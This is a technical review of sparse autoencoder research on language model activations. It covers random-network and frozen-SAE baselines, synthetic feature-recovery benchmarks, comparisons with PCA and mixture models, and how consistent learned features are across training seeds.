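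Another forum discussion includes a thought experiment about a network that draws animals. Its later layers have fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length, and use all of them for every drawing. An SAE with thousands of latents might still find "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal is a rare combination of the fifty values. The activations would then have a sparse description even though the network computes with a dense one. Someone replied in the same discussion that features are sparse across tasks but may be dense within a task, because a language model performs a great many tasks but only about one at a time. The variables for drawing animals might all be active together, but they would be inactive while the model reads Latin or writes code.

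Heap and colleagues mention two earlier results that contrast with their own. In one of them, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random transformers. Heap and colleagues reply that a language concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and often corresponds to a single word, while a useful chess concept need not be rare.

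A chess feature such as "there is a knight on f3" depends on the moves so far, so a network has to compute it rather than read it off the current token. The chess result therefore suggests that trained and random networks look alike mainly when the scoring gives full credit for detecting single words.

In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, automatic interpretability scores did separate the trained network from a random one. This fits the pattern in Pythia, where the smallest models showed the largest gap. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing beyond what is in random networks.

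### Artificial activations with known features

Random networks test for false discoveries. To find out what SAEs miss, researchers need data whose features they know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions:

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (usually close to 1), and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

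In one version of the test, the features differed widely in frequency, as they seem to in language models. The most common appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. (In a Matryoshka SAE, nested subsets of the latents must each rebuild the activation on their own.) The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features.

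The features that BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered were almost all among the most frequent. BatchTopK found 297, fewer than 10% of the features in the dictionary. If these were exactly the 297 most common, they would still account for about 60% of all feature occurrences in the data.

This explanation does not work for the version in which every feature was equally frequent, where BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 3 of the 3,200 features but explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore have the correct dictionary size and L0, reproduce two thirds of the variance, and still get almost every direction wrong. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data.

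Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction objective causes the failure, because it rewards any sparse description that rebuilds the input. But TopK also trains on reconstruction error, so the objective cannot be the whole explanation. The rule for choosing active latents evidently matters a lot. TopK's success is also sensitive to k. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a different synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

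The test is also harder than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of real SAE dictionaries, but interference also depends on how many features are active. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.1. With 20 active features of strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive feature's direction typically add up to a magnitude of 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then appear at least as strong as an active one by chance. An encoder that measured activations along the correct directions would often choose the wrong latents.

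The same calculation for one of their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 latents and 160 active, gives about five such false signals compared with 160 real ones. This assumes that Gemma has as many features as the SAE has latents, and that those features point in random directions. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true. Still, failure on the artificial data does not imply an equally bad failure on Gemma.

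#### When the answer is too dense

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used less crowded data, with 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. At most about eight features were active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. In most runs, some features could occur only with a partner, to test when SAEs would merge the two. The SAEs had an L1 penalty, so their L0 could vary.

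None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all 256 features, and none merged a pair in the way the experiment tested for. The criterion for recovery was strict, requiring every feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, but even single matches were rare, at 215 out of a possible 51,200. The median feature's best match had an average cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Doubling the training made almost no difference for the setting that Plascencia tested, and none of a further 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common method recovered a complete dictionary.

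The codes were far too dense. With 256 latents and no paired features, an average input contained eight features but activated about 123 latents. Across all settings, the share of latents active was 9.9 to 27.9 times the share of features present. The lowest ratio came from a dictionary with 512 latents, and it understates the error, since about 120 latents were active for six features, or 20 times too many. Plascencia counted any value above 10⁻⁸ as active, so a higher threshold might give lower figures.

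A dense code can rebuild these activations even if its directions don't match the true features, because any 64 independent directions form a basis. The L1 penalty is supposed to discourage such codes, but the strongest penalty tested was only 0.01 per unit of activity. A stronger penalty might not have helped, though, since the match with the true features was best at 0.003 and worse at 0.01.

L1 SAEs don't always fail this way. Heap and colleagues found a middle range of penalties at which SAEs recovered the features in their own artificial data almost perfectly. That data had two features per dimension instead of four, and fewer were active at once. Plascencia's result nevertheless shows that SAEs can err in either direction. Fixing L0 can make activations look sparser than they are, and an L1 penalty can make them look much denser.

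#### A more realistic benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, unlike real features. *SynthSAEBench* adds correlations and a hierarchy, in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. It gives the SAEs only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

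The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when features were present. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was in the activations and a linear classifier could read it. Part of the gap comes from training without labels, and part may come from the small dictionary, which makes latents more likely to mix several features.

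*SynthSAEBench* also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while matching the true features poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the highest explained variance of all the designs but did poorly at matching the true features. When *SynthSAEBench* packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at matching the features.

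The ranking of designs is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK matched the features best and Matryoshka worst, although Matryoshka had done best in the benchmark's own experiments. The two sets of experiments used different training settings and measures of recovery.

In all these data sets, the features are sparse and linear by construction. SAEs still fail to recover many of them, so a similar failure on a language model would not show that the model lacks sparse features. *SynthSAEBench* draws the same conclusion and identifies the SAEs as the bottleneck.

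### SAEs with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used another kind of null model. They kept the trained language model and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
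- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stay at random values, and the directions and activation thresholds learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, the encoder learns freely, and each direction may move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and evaluated them on explained variance, automatic interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as a text's language, from only one or five latents. For causal editing, they took sentences such as "Paris is in France", replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan without changing other facts about it.

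These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma, all with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

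The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Only about 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder version scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. But their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all four. The soft-frozen baseline produces the near-ties on interpretability and causal editing, and the frozen-decoder baseline produces the one on probing. The gap in probing is larger when the probe uses five latents instead of one.

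Latents in the soft-frozen version can still line up partly with meaningful features, and a latent can be useful without lining up completely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the latents cannot line up with meaningful features. But a direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point still has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 that can point in any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

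Letting the directions move slightly increased explained variance from 0.430, when they were completely frozen, to 0.691 in the soft-frozen version, where each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction. Both versions drew their starting directions in the same way.

The encoder also matters because it determines when the latents are active, which affects both interpretability and probing, and it learns freely in both versions that restrict the decoder. Interpretability was much lower in the version where the encoder could not learn. The better of the two frozen decoders was also not entirely random, since Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations.

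Ordinary training seems to move an SAE's directions less than one might expect. After a tenth of its training, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82, close to its final 0.86, but the cosines between its directions and their random starting points were still mostly around 0.8. A fully trained SAE's directions may therefore keep part of their random start, which could also affect whether separate training runs learn the same directions.

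The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so the baseline, an edit that does nothing, should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On Gemma's later layer, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones at least 0.49. In these two layers, the score barely distinguishes good SAEs from useless ones. It does distinguish them in Gemma's middle layer, where the frozen decoder's 0.554 is not far above the 0.5 baseline.

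Across all the models and layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons and at causal editing in 20 of 30. Each version had three training runs.

Some of the near-ties may also reflect noise in the measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. He estimated that a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 for probing with one latent, or 0.012 with five. In the table, the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by 0.029 with one latent, which is below the threshold for single scores, and by 0.052 with five, which is above it. Chanin also found that scores on two other measures from the same benchmark suite can get worse as an SAE trains, so SAE scores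 can be misleading even without a random baseline.

An early version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The frozen baselines support the narrower claim in the ICML 2026 abstract, that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The paper also describes its aim as better evaluation, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

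All four versions in the table, including the one with random directions, had an L0 of 160, so this measure of sparsity is no evidence of what an SAE has learned. Explained variance is more informative. With the same number of active latents, learned directions reconstructed Gemma's activations much better than random ones, just as Olshausen and Field's learned dictionary gave a higher kurtosis than their random one. Part of the gain doesn't require sparse features, since matching the covariance of the activations raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570. Random directions are also a weak baseline, and PCA would be a stronger one.

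## Do sparse decompositions reconstruct activations better than dense ones?

*Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) points out that no linear method reconstructs data with a smaller squared error than PCA for a given number of coefficients. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) nevertheless reconstruct activations much better than PCA when both use the same number of nonzero coefficients. How much we can infer about sparsity from this depends on what else the comparison holds equal and on what other kinds of structure could give SAEs the same advantage.

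### What a fair comparison holds equal

Keeping 64 principal components and keeping 64 SAE latents both describe an activation with 64 numbers. But the components are the same for every token, while an SAE selects its 64 from thousands of latents and can select different ones for each token, so its description also has to include which latents were selected.

The SAE also has more directions available. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the dictionary as shared infrastructure and does not count its size. That is reasonable if one dictionary is used for billions of tokens, but it means a method can improve its accuracy with a bigger dictionary and incur no penalty.

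Even the number of coefficients can be ambiguous. Some recent methods, such as the one in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), group directions into blocks, so the code is sparse across blocks and dense within each. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) compares a block method with an SAE on a model of driving scenes. Both dictionaries have 4,096 directions and both methods select 64 units per token, but a unit is one direction in the SAE and four in the block method. The block method can therefore use 256 coefficients per token, while the SAE can use only 64.

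### One direction can dominate the score

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take extremely large values on a few tokens, such as the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, with four latents per neuron and 64 latents active at a time. The massive values caused the first principal component (PC1) to account for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

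Let w be PC1's share of the variance, and let U stand for the share of variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up separately, so

U_total = w × U_PC1 + (1 − w) × U_rest

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible and gives

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and U_total is 0.00037, so U_rest is about 0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A single coefficient along PC1 would have explained 99.89% of the total. The factor 1/(1 − w) is about 890 for Qwen, 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B.

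Total explained variance can also hide improvements. Delisle and Tan trained further SAEs on activations without PC1 and added PC1 back afterwards, a method they call bypass. In Qwen, bypass raised total explained variance only from 99.963% to 99.976%, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction damaged its predictions 44% less.

Many published SAEs are much less affected. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the median ratio of error outside PC1 to total error is between 1.02 and 1.05. Normalising the length of each activation before training seems to be part of the reason. The ratio is about 99 for Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, but falls to about 1.03 when the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths are removed.

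### PCA and SAEs with 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with PCA on only the variance outside PC1. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA used the 64 components with the largest coefficients on each token, so the components could vary by token, as an SAE's active features do. The table gives the share of this variance that each method left unexplained.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE with bypass |
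|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

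The SAE reconstructs activations better than PCA in every model, even though the comparison slightly favours PCA. Both versions of PCA could use all 64 coefficients outside PC1, while the ordinary SAE also had to reconstruct PC1 with its 64 latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, reconstructing PC1 took about 63 of those latents. Bypass removes this disadvantage, which matters most in Qwen.

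Each SAE was trained once and scored on activations it had seen in training. Memorisation explains little of the SAEs' lead, though, because Llama's SAEs left 0.255 unexplained on fresh text, compared with 0.247 on the training activations.

Dictionary size is a more serious difference, because the SAE has four times as many directions as adaptive PCA. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, the unexplained share was 0.131 with 6,144 latents, 0.149 with 3,072 and 0.176 with 1,536. If the trend continues, an SAE with 768 latents, the number of directions PCA has in GPT-2, would have a somewhat higher unexplained share, but still well below adaptive PCA's 0.36. An SAE with 3,072 latents and only 32 active left 0.183 unexplained, less than adaptive PCA did with twice as many coefficients.

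### The cost of naming the active latents

Specifying which 64 of the Llama SAE's 16,384 latents are used takes about 600 bits. Each latent takes 14 bits to identify, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so 64 take 896, but their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(64!) ≈ 296. Adaptive PCA chooses 64 of about 4,096 components, which takes about 470 bits. Fixed PCA always uses the same components, so it needs no bits for this.

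Encoding the coefficient values also takes bits. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) counts bits for both the index and the value of each active latent. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) allows 7 bits for each value, which cannot be negative. It estimates that the code of a GPT-2 SAE takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 neurons at 7 bits each. However, the two figures are for different levels of accuracy, because the neurons reproduce the activation almost exactly and the SAE does not.

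At 7 bits per value, the SAE's code for a Llama token takes 64 × 7 + 600 ≈ 1,050 bits. A PCA coefficient can be negative and needs an eighth bit, so fixed PCA could keep 131 components in the same number of bits. PCA sorts components by variance, so each of the extra 67 explains no more than any of the first 64, which together explained 31%. All 131 therefore explain at most 63% and leave at least 37% unexplained, compared with the SAE's 25%. In Qwen and the Gemma models, this bound is too loose to show whether fixed PCA would catch up. Adaptive PCA could keep only about five more coefficients, and the same reasoning shows that it would still trail the SAE in all nine models.

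A better dense code might do much better than fixed PCA. Eight bits per coefficient is more precision than needed when the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance. In the usual approximation, giving a component b bits leaves 2^(−2b) of its variance as rounding error, so the first bit captures three quarters of the variance. *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) uses this rule to compress image tokens with PCA. At 256 bits per token, it spreads the bits over 153 of 512 components, an average of fewer than two bits each. An SAE's values could also be stored with fewer bits, but identifying its active latents would still take 600 bits.

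The SAE therefore keeps its lead over adaptive PCA even after counting the bits needed to name its active latents, but a lead over the best dense code with the same number of bits remains unproven. Comparing codes by their number of active units is also sensible, because someone who inspects a model has to interpret each one, and 64 latents are less work than several hundred coarse components.

### Locally dense rivals

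PCA uses one set of axes for the whole activation space. A locally dense method divides the space into regions and gives each region its own few axes. An SAE also divides the space into regions. Within each one, the same latents are active and the output is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that the most accurate autoencoder of this general kind is a form of clustering with a separate PCA in each cluster. SAEs lose some accuracy because all regions share one dictionary. But the theorem doesn't account for the storage the axes need. With 64 of 16,384 latents active, there are about 2⁶⁰⁰ possible regions, far too many for each to have its own PCA.

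Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a practical number of regions. They fitted mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs) to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with between 1,000 and 32,000 regions. An MFA describes an activation as

x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of the region, W holds ten directions that belong to it, and z holds the position along them. An MFA is sparse in one respect and dense in another. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022), a textbook, describes the choice of a single mixture component as a maximally sparse code, whereas the coordinates of a factor analyser are typically all non-zero. With 8,000 regions, the choice takes about 13 bits and the position ten numbers.

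Shafran and colleagues tested whether the parts of an MFA correspond to variables that the model uses. In the benchmark they used, a learned mask selects the parts of a decomposition that carry one variable, such as the continent of a place or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They then change those parts and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

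| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

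PCA beats the SAE in four of the eight rows, so the SAE's large lead in reconstruction doesn't carry over to this task. The MFA beats the SAE in all eight. It may have had an advantage, though, because Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's training data and took the other scores from the benchmark's paper. When they restricted the mask to the regions' centres in Gemma, accuracy on continents, languages and countries hardly changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Information about places seems to lie in which region an activation belongs to, while information about answer position seems to lie in the dense coordinates within that region.

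Their comparison of interpretability is less convincing. Weighted by length, interpretable parts made up 96% of an MFA's decomposition and 29% of an SAE's. But the MFA had only two parts per activation, and the criteria differed. Human annotators judged whether the MFA's coordinates placed an activation among similar ones, while a language model mostly judged whether an SAE latent's published description fit the context.

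Single dense directions can also be good detectors. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared one principal component with several SAE latents in a model of neutrino observations. An SAE latent scored 0.911 at recognising clean events and the component scored 0.846, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On high-charge events, the component clearly beat the latent that tracked charge on average.

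Sparse codes do better than dense activations on some matching tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested whether simple corrections to dense activations could replace SAE latents weighted by rarity. The strongest correction was whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions. It matched or beat the latents only on two pairs of knowledge graphs. On two libraries of formal mathematics, no correction came close to matching the latents. In these cases, the SAE's advantage came from more than avoiding a few dominant directions.

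Some rivals replace straight directions with curved shapes. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, reconstructed the products of every pair of neuron values instead of the values themselves. A latent in their model is a weighted sum of squared projections, such as

(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have the same length, this sum is constant on a circle in their plane, so one latent can represent the whole circle. In Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), latents built from a single squared projection had the highest error, those that combined a few had lower error, and those with no limit on the number had the lowest. Latents with looser limits should fit at least as well, so this order alone is weak evidence for curved features. Comparison with SAEs is also awkward because bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the products, which are the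 same for x and −x, while SAEs normally train on x itself. The earlier paper *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) found that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the products better than SAEs do, but called direct comparison "subtle".

### What a lead over PCA shows

A method that chooses which components to use for each point can reconstruct even Gaussian data better than PCA, the best linear method, so the SAE's lead over PCA does not show that activations are non-Gaussian. In a Gaussian distribution with 4,096 dimensions and equal variance in each, any 64 fixed components explain 1.6% of the variance, while the 64 largest for each point explain about 12%. The SAE's lead over adaptive PCA is better evidence, because both methods choose components for each point. In Llama that lead is so large (0.25 compared with 0.59) that it probably reflects non-Gaussian structure, though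 that structure need not consist of sparse features that add together.

Sparse decompositions could have the same lead if activations lie on curved surfaces. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle. One PCA coefficient explains half of the variance, but an SAE with 20 latents spaced around the circle, one active at a time, explains about 99%. Two dense coordinates describe the data exactly, though, and it doesn't contain 20 separate features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement of latents tiling. They show that an SAE can also represent a curved shape with a compact group of latents that together span it.

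Tight clusters would have a similar effect, since an SAE could give each cluster its own latent. The description would be sparse, but its latents would be mutually exclusive labels, not features that combine.

Variation in vector length is a less likely explanation here. It may account for much of the apparent sparsity of natural images, where a spherical model beat independent component analysis. But tripling an activation triples all of its coefficients, so the best 64 still explain the same share of the activation. BatchTopK could benefit from variation in length by using more latents on long activations and fewer on short ones, but Delisle and Tan used TopK, which cannot do this.

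To separate these explanations, researchers could train SAEs of the same size, with the same number of active latents, on artificial activations that keep only some properties of the real ones.

| Artificial data | What it keeps | What a lower error on real activations would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance | The variance in every direction | Some non-Gaussian structure |
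| The same cloud with the real variation in length (measured after whitening) | Variance and variation in length | Structure that depends on direction |
| Samples from a fitted MFA | Clusters and the main axes within them | Structure that the clusters miss, such as features that combine freely |

Fixed PCA would score the same on the matched Gaussian cloud as on the real data, so any change in the SAE's lead would have to come from the SAE. The MFA control tests more directly for features that combine. If 100 features are active three at a time, they can form 161,700 combinations. An SAE could describe them with 100 latents, but a mixture might need a separate region for each combination. A tie between the SAE and the mixture would not rule out sparse features, because a mixture with enough regions can approximate any distribution.

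Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) came close to running the Gaussian control in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They fitted sparse dictionaries, divided the sum of each input's coefficients by the typical largest coefficient, and added a penalty for reconstruction error. If the active features are equally strong and the reconstruction is perfect, this measure equals the number of active features. It separated artificial sparse data from Gaussian data, from heavy-tailed data distributed equally in every direction, and from data whose coordinates have equal size and random signs. Token embeddings from BERT, GPT-2 and other models scored much lower (sparser) than the Gaussian data.

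But each of these controls had equal variance in every direction, which embeddings generally don't have. A Gaussian cloud with nearly all its variance in 20 directions needs only about 20 coefficients per point, so it would look sparse next to a cloud that fills hundreds of dimensions. Some of the difference that Deng and colleagues found may therefore come from unequal variances alone.

No published study appears to have run the control with matched covariance on a language model's activations, although it requires little more than a covariance matrix and a second SAE. A large gap in reconstruction accuracy between the real and artificial data would show how much of that accuracy depends on non-Gaussian structure, but a small gap would be harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues note that even truly sparse data starts to look Gaussian when its features greatly outnumber its dimensions.

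## Do separate analyses find the same sparse features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a model's activations contain definite sparse features that an SAE can find, SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same features, only in a different order. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features by training several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and comparing the feature directions they learn.

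Runs can also agree because they share settings or starting weights. Two TopK SAEs with 64 active latents have the same L0 whatever the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

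The shape of the data can produce matches too. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle and two SAEs each cover it with 20 latents, 18° apart. No matter how the two sets are rotated, every latent in one SAE lies within 9° of a latent in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.987. By the usual threshold of 0.7, all 20 latents would count as features found by both SAEs, even though the circle has no preferred directions.

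Disagreement between SAEs is also ambiguous, because they can find different features even when the activations determine a single set. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues proved in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that an SAE trained on part of the data converges on the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both must have the same objective, see enough data and reach the best solution, and there must be only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. Only the last condition is about whether the activations determine the features. A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction doesn't meet it, because rotating the whole dictionary leaves the error unchanged.

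### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. For each pair of SAEs, an algorithm matched the latents one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

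Of nine SAEs trained on Pythia, the first two shared 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

These figures are far above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine of about 0.15. But the 0.7 threshold is lenient. It allows angles of up to about 46°, so two "shared" latents can still differ considerably.

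Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents.

Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. Agreement also depends on the amount of training data, even when that amount hardly affects reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly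 as well as the reference's did, with a modest gap at 5 million tokens.

Even these figures may be too high. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example matched pairs, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that early in training, an SAE's directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting directions. Two directions that moved independently from the same start would then have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, whether or not they represented the same feature.

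### Why the most important latents disagree

Delisle and Tan found that the SAE latents with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. They ranked latents by setting each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse GPT-2 then predicted the next token. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

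The cause is the dominant first principal component (PC1), which many different sets of latents can reconstruct. Let v be a unit vector along PC1, and consider an activation av, with a > 0.

1. A single latent along v, with value a, rebuilds the activation exactly.
2. Two latents at 60° to v, on opposite sides of it, can do the same. Their directions are d₁ = ½v + (√3/2)u and d₂ = ½v − (√3/2)u, where u is perpendicular to v. If both have the value a, the parts along u cancel and the sum is av.
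3. Another run can use a different perpendicular direction u′, also perpendicular to u. Its two latents rebuild the activation equally well, but their cosines with the first run's latents are only ½ × ½ = ¼.
4. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are. As long as the limit leaves room for two latents, training has no reason to prefer any of these solutions.

The same arithmetic explains why such latents seem important. Setting d₂ to zero leaves ad₁, which has a squared error of a². Three quarters of that error lies along u, along which the original activation had no component. Much of the damage therefore comes from disrupting the cancellation.

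In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole latents one at a time. Across the ten models they studied, between 38 and 106 latents jointly reconstructed PC1, about 1% of those in use.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it is lower for the single latent, which has a total value of a, than for the pair, which has 2a. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, agreement among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

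With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 per SAE to about 1,307, and 72% of them now recurred. The runs still divided PC1, but the penalty made them divide it in more similar ways. This contradicts the prediction from the simple example that one latent along PC1 should replace the others.

Bypass, which keeps PC1 out of the SAE's training, also restored agreement. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred without any correction.

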